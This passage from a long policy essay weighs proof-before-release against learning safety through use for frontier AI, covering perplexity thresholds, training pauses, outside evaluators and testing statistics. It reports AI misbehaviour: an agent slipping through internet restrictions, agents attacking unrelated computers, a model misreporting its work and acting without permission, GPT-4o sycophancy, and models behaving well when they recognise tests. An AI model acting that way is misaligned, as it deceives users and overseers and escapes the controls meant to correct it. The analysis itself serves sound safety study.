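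Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they complied with it. thezvi supports both points but doubts that the first two principles would have much effect. He thinks a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. Amodei's proposed power to block a model would partly address this, but a regulator could use it only if the tests could produce a clear failure.

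The waiting period is the most original of the five. METR's estimate suggests that AI already speeds up Anthropic's work on new models, but people still take part in that work. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which would leave people out. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta reports that Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod", which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. During the wait, researchers could study the new model before it helped develop the next one.

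Anthropic is trying out a much shorter version of the proposed law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the terms, and the other main difference is who is in charge.

| | Proposed law | Anthropic's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days from the end of training |
| Which models | Frontier models with a large gain in capability | Models that raise the highest level of performance |
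| Forbidden use | Advancing the next frontier models | Research to make the next generation more capable |
| Exempt use | Safety work | Security and safety research, once Anthropic judges the model safe to use internally |
| Who can change the length | A qualified agency could extend it | Anthropic |

The length of the wait could matter a good deal if AI took over the whole process. If each model could design and train its successor in a single day, a 14-day wait would allow about 24 generations a year, a 60-day wait about six and a 90-day wait about four. Even a 14-day wait would limit the process somewhat, and Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

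But a waiting period limits only how often a new generation can arrive, and each could still be far more capable than the last. It also helps only if researchers can find a model's problems in that time. The exemption for safety work may also be hard to police, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it a better product too.

### Perplexity as a threshold

Setting capability thresholds requires a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better than they can now.

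Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. After reading the start of a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, researchers take a text that it did not train on and look at the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next. For a text of $N$ tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position $i$:

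$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{log-perplexity}}$$

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. The log-perplexity is a third of ln 64, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

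Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. The middle column below converts them into the average probability (geometric mean) of the correct token, making the usual assumption that the scores use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
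| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in the range in the last row, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He also writes that nobody could have predicted that the earlier abilities would appear at these particular scores. A perplexity limit would therefore be a precaution against abilities that we can't foresee.

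Perplexity has some advantages as a basis for a limit. Developers can track it during pretraining and stop before they cross the line, which would be harder with the American bill's limits on what a system can do. It also reflects gains from better algorithms, which a cap on computing power would miss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, made this point in reactions that thezvi collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

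Perplexity's main weakness is that it measures only pretraining. A model can do far more when it works through a problem step by step before answering, but its perplexity stays the same. Thezvi notes that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously in that time. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score might not have stopped any of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, and OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations.

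Limits spaced evenly along the log-perplexity scale could also allow larger and larger jumps in ability. No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a file, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Pachocki expects that as models approach the lowest possible score, smaller improvements in the score will go with larger gains in ability.

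Comparing companies is even harder. OpenAI calculated its scores on private code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify them. Other developers would have to run the test on the same text, and even then their results could differ because their models divide text into tokens differently. In the example above, a model that gave the text an overall probability of 1/64 had a perplexity of 4. Another model that gave it the same probability but split it into six tokens instead of three would have a perplexity of 2, which looks much better even though both models predicted the text equally well.

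Researchers can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, but differences in training data are harder to correct for. A model trained on a lot of code will do well on a test made of code, even if a rival is more capable overall. A binding limit would make this worse, since a company close to the limit could gain by leaving out training data that resembled the test. Microsoft's AI chief has also said that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

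Pachocki named no first limit and no date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that he did not specify how developers would measure the progress in monitoring that would let them exceed the limit, or who would verify that progress. His one example of such progress is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or programs read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

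Altman and Brockman apply the same idea when they propose that the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. This is a sensible place to begin, because the case for going in stages depends on learning from each model. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, and Pachocki expects them to recognise tests more often. If that continues, developers will get worse evidence from each new model when they need it to be better.

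### When conditions changed what companies did

The clearest case of a threshold taking effect came in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, which it had not yet released, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused internal work on the model until that work met stricter security standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Eleven days later it disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring, one of the new safeguards, added 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the monitored activity. Astra went on sale in early September. Since OpenAI was also reacting to the Hugging Face hack, it is unclear how much the threshold would have achieved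 by itself.

Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Altman and Brockman say the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause is evidence that the company will stop when a safeguard fails, which is weaker than refusing to start until the safeguard works.

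Soon afterwards OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not among the paused models. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Testers found these faults before the public could use the model, which is how staged review should work. But OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further for later products, so the decision kept one version off the market without undoing the underlying advance. Thezvi notes that Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business.

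Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, by at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. It has not acknowledged any failure that led to the delay. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, WPXI reports. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, began moving over a hundred more, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It kept selling new models, releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

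So both companies have accepted delays to their own disadvantage, and critics who call such conditions mere publicity have to account for that. But the known delays lasted weeks, and the companies themselves chose when to start them and how much improvement would be enough to continue. In Anthropic's case, the public doesn't know what result in January would lead to a further delay.

### Companies that set their own thresholds

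A company that sets its own threshold can move it when it becomes inconvenient. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not kept the promise. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that the current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Even so, Anthropic had dropped the detailed warning-sign tests it originally promised, and in 2026 it withdrew a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell short.

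OpenAI's 2025 framework explicitly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These are reasonable restrictions, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

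Karnofsky has a partial answer. If nobody yet knows which levels of capability are dangerous, the first thresholds will often be wrong, and a company that never revised them would be ignoring what it had learned. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list the open questions and eventually settle them. These signs help distinguish learning from backsliding. It would help more if companies had to publish the evidence for each change before they knew whether their next model would pass. A company that loosens a limit a week before a model would have exceeded it deserves much less trust than one that loosens it a year earlier because of new research.

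Outside assessors could make quiet changes harder. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, among them METR and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Apollo will test claims, for example that OpenAI's training did not reward models for working against their developers. The terms of Apollo's agreement, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Altman had promised access like an employee's, but researchers told NPR that the actual terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's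 *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI said it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

An assessor can report that a company has moved its threshold but can't make the company put it back. Only a regulator could do that, as Amodei accepts. He presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and argues that compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because a single company that broke the rules could endanger the public. The objection therefore holds against voluntary thresholds but is much weaker against his proposed law, under which an agency would set the levels and could stop a training run. Altman and Brockman also want shared standards, so that cautious companies don't fall behind careless ones, but they leave open how anyone would enforce them. Without enforcement, a company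 that wanted to build the next model could still decide for itself that its safeguards were sufficient.

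## The case for learning safety through use

Advocates of learning through use reject the demand for proof beforehand, whether it covers only superintelligence or every step towards it. They argue that people make a technology safe mainly by using it on a small scale, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. They add that waiting for proof leaves people suffering from problems the system would have cured or prevented.

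### Trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky developed this argument in disputes over chemicals and nuclear power. Four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident began, he wrote a letter, *Trial Without Error* (1979), asking whether the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He thought it did not, and in 1988 he expanded the argument into a book, *Searching for Safety*.

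Trial and error means accepting small dangers to discover and reduce larger ones. Under the opposite rule, "trial without error", nobody may try anything until they know it will do no harm. Wildavsky objected that people discover many errors only by making them, so this rule removes the means of learning along with the risk. According to Contemporary Thinkers' summary of his work, he added that requiring the practice experts now consider safest stops anyone from finding a safer one. Banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use can also push manufacturers towards a poorly understood substitute.

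Wildavsky usually preferred resilience to anticipation. Resilience is the ability to recover from errors and learn from them. Anticipation means preventing dangers in advance, so it works only against dangers that somebody has predicted correctly. But a town that can restore its power quickly will be better off after a storm, a cyberattack or a fault that nobody thought of.

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer uses a similar argument to conclude that inventors should not normally have to "seek the blessing of public officials" before they develop and release something new. Anyone who wants to intervene in the name of safety bears the burden of proof, as Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* explains. The 2023 pause letter proposed the reverse. Thierer still leaves room for testing, certification and some regulation.

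### Deaths from delay

In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong precaution also forbids precautions, because they create risks of their own. A precaution can deny people a benefit that would have kept them alive. It can push them towards a more dangerous substitute, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. It can also make people poorer through its cost, and poorer people tend to be less healthy.

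Sunstein illustrates the last point with arsenic in American drinking water. A stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year. It might have saved as few as six lives a year, or more than 100 on the worst assumptions about arsenic. Some economists estimate that every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, in which case the limit would have caused nearly 30 deaths a year. Others put the figure at $50 million, which would mean four deaths a year. Without endorsing any of these estimates, Sunstein argues that a rule against every plausible serious risk would forbid both the stricter limit and the looser one, so a regulator could not use it to choose between them.

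The most familiar case is the approval of medicines. In an invented example, a regulator can approve a new heart drug now or order another two-year trial, which will reveal whether the drug has a lethal side effect. If the drug is good, it would save 1,000 lives a year, so waiting for the trial would result in 2,000 preventable deaths. If it is harmful, approving it now would kill 3,000 patients before doctors noticed and the regulator withdrew it.

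| | If the drug is good | If the drug is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now | No avoidable deaths | 3,000 deaths |
| Wait two years | 2,000 deaths | No avoidable deaths |

If the chance that the drug is harmful is 20 per cent, approving it costs 600 lives on average (0.2 × 3,000) and waiting costs 1,600 (0.8 × 2,000). The two options are equally bad when the chance of harm, $p$, satisfies

$$3{,}000\,p = 2{,}000\,(1-p), \qquad p = 0.4$$

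A regulator who wanted only to minimise deaths would therefore approve the drug unless the chance of harm was above 40 per cent.

A real regulator might well wait at 20 per cent, because the two groups of victims are not equally visible. Investigators can trace many of the patients whom a bad drug kills, and their families know whom to blame. Patients who die during a delay die of heart disease, and their families cannot tell whether the drug would have saved them. Sunstein argues that people notice some risks more than others because they dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, and because they pay most attention to dangers that come readily to mind. Officials also have a career reason to wait, since approving a lethal drug can cost them their jobs.

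The example supports weighing both errors, but not dropping trials. The regulator could estimate a 20 per cent chance of harm only because somebody had already tested the drug. In practice, drug regulators require trials before a drug goes on sale and collect reports of side effects afterwards. Anyone who attempts the same calculation for AI has to guess nearly every number in it.

### AI as a normal technology

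The best-known version of this view for AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. A laboratory can invent a better method quickly, but it takes much longer for companies to build products with it and for people to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, so they want regulators to concentrate on how people use it.

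One argument for learning safety through use is that tests before release often miss important problems. The American health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors use to treat sepsis. In testing, the tool was therefore partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made, which it could not do for patients who had not yet been diagnosed.

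A second difficulty is that the same ability can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no developer can make a model impossible to misuse, and that the main defences belong in places such as email filters and browsers. If they are right, even an excellent argument for a model's safety would leave out much of what determines whether the model does harm.

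Narayanan and Kapoor have since refined this position. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stressed that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought that AI might justify banning some products as too dangerous to sell. They pointed out that the American government once restricted encryption software because officials feared it would help criminals. Courts and later administrations lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments may sometimes act before harm occurs, but want a stronger justification for doing so, especially if a less restrictive measure would work.

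*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, which criticises Narayanan and Kapoor's view, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because slow adoption by hospitals and law firms is weak evidence of what an AI system could do without anybody adopting it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow-moving organisations.

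### What would replace proof beforehand

Advocates of learning through use would begin with gradual release. Narayanan and Kapoor expect systems to be given riskier work after they have done less risky work well. They contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took over two decades because safety limited how much each new version could drive. Waymo, the most cautious of the companies they compare, ended up ahead, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as evidence that markets can reward safety. But the outcome also depended on a regulator who could take the licence away, so it is poor evidence for removing the need for permission altogether.

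Gradual release helps only if somebody finds out what went wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor want rules that require companies to report harmful incidents, along with protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. The AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it misses whatever journalists don't hear about or don't find interesting.

Liability would make companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to prevent it without a regulator having to say how. It works well when a car hits a pedestrian, because investigators can usually establish the cause, but badly for social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm the recommendation algorithms do. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that uncertain liability may discourage useful products. Liability also requires someone to decide what counts as harm, and the blog post *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean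 Anything* (2017) concedes that neither advocates of precaution nor advocates of permissionless innovation have a widely accepted definition of technological harm.

In their programme, Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise resilience most, which means strengthening the things that AI might be used to attack so that attacks are less likely to succeed and less damaging if they do. Against AI-assisted hacking, they would pay experts to find weaknesses in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids, and give defenders AI tools to help. Against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures would help against an attacker using any model, including one from a country that ignored every safety rule. They would also cost public money and require many agencies to cooperate, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is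 bad at this.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI discovered a serious fault in a ChatGPT update only after releasing it to the public. The update, rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025, made GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

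*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several kinds of test that OpenAI ran before releasing the update. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users to compare it with the old one, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

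The cause was hard to find in advance because OpenAI had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes this reward and the other changes together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had concentrated on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

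This supports Wildavsky up to a point. Nobody had written the right test, and a few days of general use revealed what the planned evaluations had missed. But the A/B test was also a small trial with real users, and its results were misleading. The users' approval was part of the problem, so asking more users whether they approved would not have helped. Learning from use, like testing, requires somebody to look for the right thing.

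The expert testers' unease also suggests that a stricter review could have stopped the update. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception and unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative, and to try some updates first on volunteers who would give direct feedback.

### When the lesson comes too late

OpenAI could withdraw the update in a day because the model ran on computers under its control. Many technologies are harder to withdraw. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

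The first half of Collingridge's dilemma supports learning through use, because it implies that a developer who promises favourable effects before release is mostly guessing. The second half is a serious objection to learning this way. Collingridge advised keeping technologies easy to change, even after they had spread. For AI, that would favour models that a company can update or withdraw over open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend open models as a source of resilience, because these spread defensive tools widely and prevent a few companies from controlling AI. They acknowledge that this would make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever appeared.

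Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will spread too fast for regulators, because they had seen no rapid adoption in tasks with serious consequences. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update gives some reason to question this. The company had noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, though no hospital or regulator had approved that use. Millions of people can start relying on a chatbot for consequential decisions without any institution adopting it, so the slow pace of institutions may offer less protection than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

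Another reply is that gradual release limits the damage from a faulty product only if the damage starts after release. In the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task during the company's own development work, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. A more gradual product launch would not have prevented this. Wildavsky's argument still applies in a sense, because OpenAI learned from the failure, but the trial began earlier than anyone intended and the people it affected had not agreed to take part.

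### Precaution against catastrophe only

Trial and error also fails when nobody can correct the error, as advocates of prohibition stress. In the drug example, the regulator could withdraw a harmful drug after 3,000 deaths. If the drug instead killed three million people before anyone could stop it, the same calculation would favour waiting whenever the chance of harm was above about 1 in 1,500.

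Sunstein accepts this and would keep precaution for such cases. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposes that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst outcomes. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he adds that politicians tend to put off precautions that impose burdens now and bring benefits much later. This bias is the opposite of the drug regulator's, because here the burden of precaution is the visible one.

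Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can rigorously estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. There is no record of similar events and no reliable model to calculate from, and forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. They think governments should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

But being unable to assign probabilities doesn't by itself justify going ahead. Economists call this situation Knightian uncertainty, and some recommend the maximin rule for it, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein discusses maximin in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* and mentions AI as a possible case. He sees serious problems with the rule if avoiding the worst case would impose high costs and risks, rule out large benefits, or create uncertain dangers of its own. All of these might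 apply to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, for instance, that confining powerful AI to a few companies would leave society more exposed if one of them lost control of its model or had it stolen. So an advocate of catastrophe-only precaution has to show both that catastrophe is possible and that a particular restriction would make it less likely overall.

Most defenders of learning through use allow exceptions, but not the same ones. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance. Thierer told the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* that precaution has a stronger case when harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Advocates of a ban on superintelligence could rarely use this exception, because they mostly warn of harm that is uncertain and some years away. An exception that requires high probability would also permit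 development with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, a risk few people would accept from any other technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede more on practical measures. In May 2026 they wrote that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that evaluations before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They doubt that such limits can hold for long, because they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani accepted that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

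The largest concession concerns recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones, and he named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He is not greatly worried about it. He and his colleagues have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers from the first trials. The team plans to repeat the tests as models improve. But if AI systems did begin to produce their own successors, the first signs would probably appear inside AI companies, before there was any public use to learn from.

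## How much confidence would be enough

Hardly anyone in the three camps demands certainty, but their best-known texts give no figure for how much risk would be acceptable. Thezvi wants the risk from superintelligence to be "far lower" than it is now, and Amodei thinks developers could make it "very small". Either phrase could mean one in a hundred or one in a billion. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and workplaces have had to be more precise.

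### The limits other industries use

No safety-critical industry has to show that accidents are impossible. Regulators limit how likely an accident may be, and the limits vary widely.

| What the limit covers | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|
| Each kind of catastrophic failure in a large aircraft | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
| Damage to the core of a US nuclear reactor | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
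| Death of a British worker because of the job | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| Death of a member of the British public because of a nearby industrial hazard | 1 in 10,000 per year |

The aircraft figure comes from European guidance, which the training firm Sassofia (2024) restates. American guidance, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, also uses average probabilities per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the number derives from an overall aim of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 kinds of failure that could each cause a fatal accident, each kind is allowed only a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight hours.

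The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the core damage figure as a benchmark. Core damage does not necessarily hurt anyone, because the containment building may hold in the radioactive material. Even so, if each of the world's roughly 400 power reactors only just met the benchmark, one core would be damaged about every 25 years.

The British figures, from the Health and Safety Executive, are ceilings. An employer below the ceiling must still reduce the risk until further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. The regulator usually stops asking for further reductions when the risk to each person is about one in a million per year.

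These British limits protect individuals, so they don't distinguish between 1,000 separate deaths and one accident that kills 1,000 people. The Health and Safety Executive has a separate criterion for large accidents, which says the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people should be no higher than 1 in 5,000 per year. At 50 deaths, that allows an average of 0.01 deaths a year. If regulators allowed the same average for an accident that killed all 8.3 billion people, the limit would be about 1 in 800 billion per year. The criterion was meant for single industrial sites, and a regulator might accept more risk from a technology with much larger benefits. But the calculation gives an idea of how strict a limit on the risk of human extinction would be if governments applied their standard for industrial accidents.

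### What a run of successful tests can show

Suppose a developer gives an AI system $n$ test tasks and it fails none of them. Its true failure rate, $p$, could still be above zero, because a system that fails rarely will often get through a test without failing. If the tasks are independent and the failure rate is the same for each, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually look for the highest failure rate that would still give a clean run 5 per cent of the time:

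$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, a developer that sees no failures in 3,000 tasks can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The table applies the rule to lower rates. Its third column assumes that each task takes ten minutes and that the developer runs 1,000 tasks at a time.

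| Failure rate to rule out | Tasks needed, with no failures | Testing time | Failures at this rate, with a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 hours | 100 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 21 days | 1 a day |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 57 years | 1 every 2.7 years |

Even a failure rate of one in a million would mean about 365 failures a year for a system that did a million tasks a day. The system would fail at least once on 63 per cent of days. This might be acceptable if a failure meant a badly worded email. It would be alarming if a failure meant deleting a hospital's records, and unacceptable if one failure could be irreversible.

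The rule also separates how sure somebody must be from how much danger may remain, which the 2023 pause letter conflated. The 5 per cent in the calculation sets how sure the developer is, and $p$ is the danger. Raising confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent would take about 2.3 times as many tests, whereas cutting the permitted failure rate to a thousandth of its value would take a thousand times as many.

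Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to observe a failure in software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With one copy under test, the first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear, on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

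Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because the faults that remain are the ones that appear least often. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time, and projected how long it would take to reach the same standard. For one program, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

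An AI developer can run extra copies of a model cheaply, an advantage that an aircraft maker lacks. Butler and Finelli accepted that engineers could test some very reliable systems if the tests ran much faster than real use, but added that somebody must also determine whether each answer is correct. Engineers can usually check the output of flight software against a specification. Nobody could read three billion transcripts of an AI agent's work, and an automatic checker that missed one failure in a hundred thousand would be too unreliable to support a claimed failure rate of one in a billion.

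### Why the rule may not hold for AI

The rule of three requires independent tests. Suppose a developer writes 300 scenarios, generates 10,000 variations of each with different names and wording, and finds no failures. If the model treats all variations of a scenario alike, the three million results provide only as much evidence as 300 independent tests, and the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the failure rate. With three million independent tests, the limit would be 1 in a million.

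A developer can multiply the failure rates of a model and its monitor only if the two fail independently. If they do, and the model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks while the monitor misses one misbehaviour in 1,000, then misbehaviour should go undetected in only one task in a million, and the developer could check each figure with a few thousand tests. But Butler and Finelli found no good grounds for assuming independence even between programs written by separate teams. A monitor built from the same AI model as the system it watches might well overlook the cases that the system gets wrong.

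Conditions in use also have to match conditions in the tests. If one real task in 1,000 involves a situation that the developer never thought to test, and the model fails in half of those cases, its real failure rate is at least 1 in 2,000, however many tests it passed. Customers constantly give models new tools and new kinds of work, and when developers update a model, the old results apply to a version that is no longer in use. Attackers add to the mismatch by trying inputs until one works. They may then share it, so a failure that almost never occurs by chance can become common in a day.

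The most serious problem is that a model might behave well whenever it recognised a test. It could then pass any number of tests while failing often in real use. This is why evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters so much to OpenAI's procedure. If a model recognised 99 per cent of three million tests, only the other 30,000 would be informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from one in a million to one in 10,000. The developer could establish even that limit only if it could tell how many tests the model had recognised.

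The rule is almost no help in estimating the risk of the disaster that advocates of prohibition fear, because developers cannot release a superintelligence 3,000 times to see how often people lose control of it. They can count small failures, such as a model's attempts to get round a restriction, and hope to learn something about large ones.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Where tests run out, people have to rely on calculation, and calculations can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when the calculated risk is very low. They pointed out that the risk calculated in a safety report, $r$, is correct only if the report's argument is sound. The total risk also has to include the case in which the argument is flawed. If $f$ is the chance of a flaw, and $d$ is the chance of a catastrophe if there is one, then

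$$\text{total risk} = (1-f)\,r + f\,d$$

Suppose a report calculates that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the total risk is about 1,000 times what the report calculated.

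An invented AI example can use less generous numbers. Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million risk that its new model will cause a catastrophe. An outside reviewer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does:

$$\text{total risk} = 0.95 \times 0.000001 + 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0005$$

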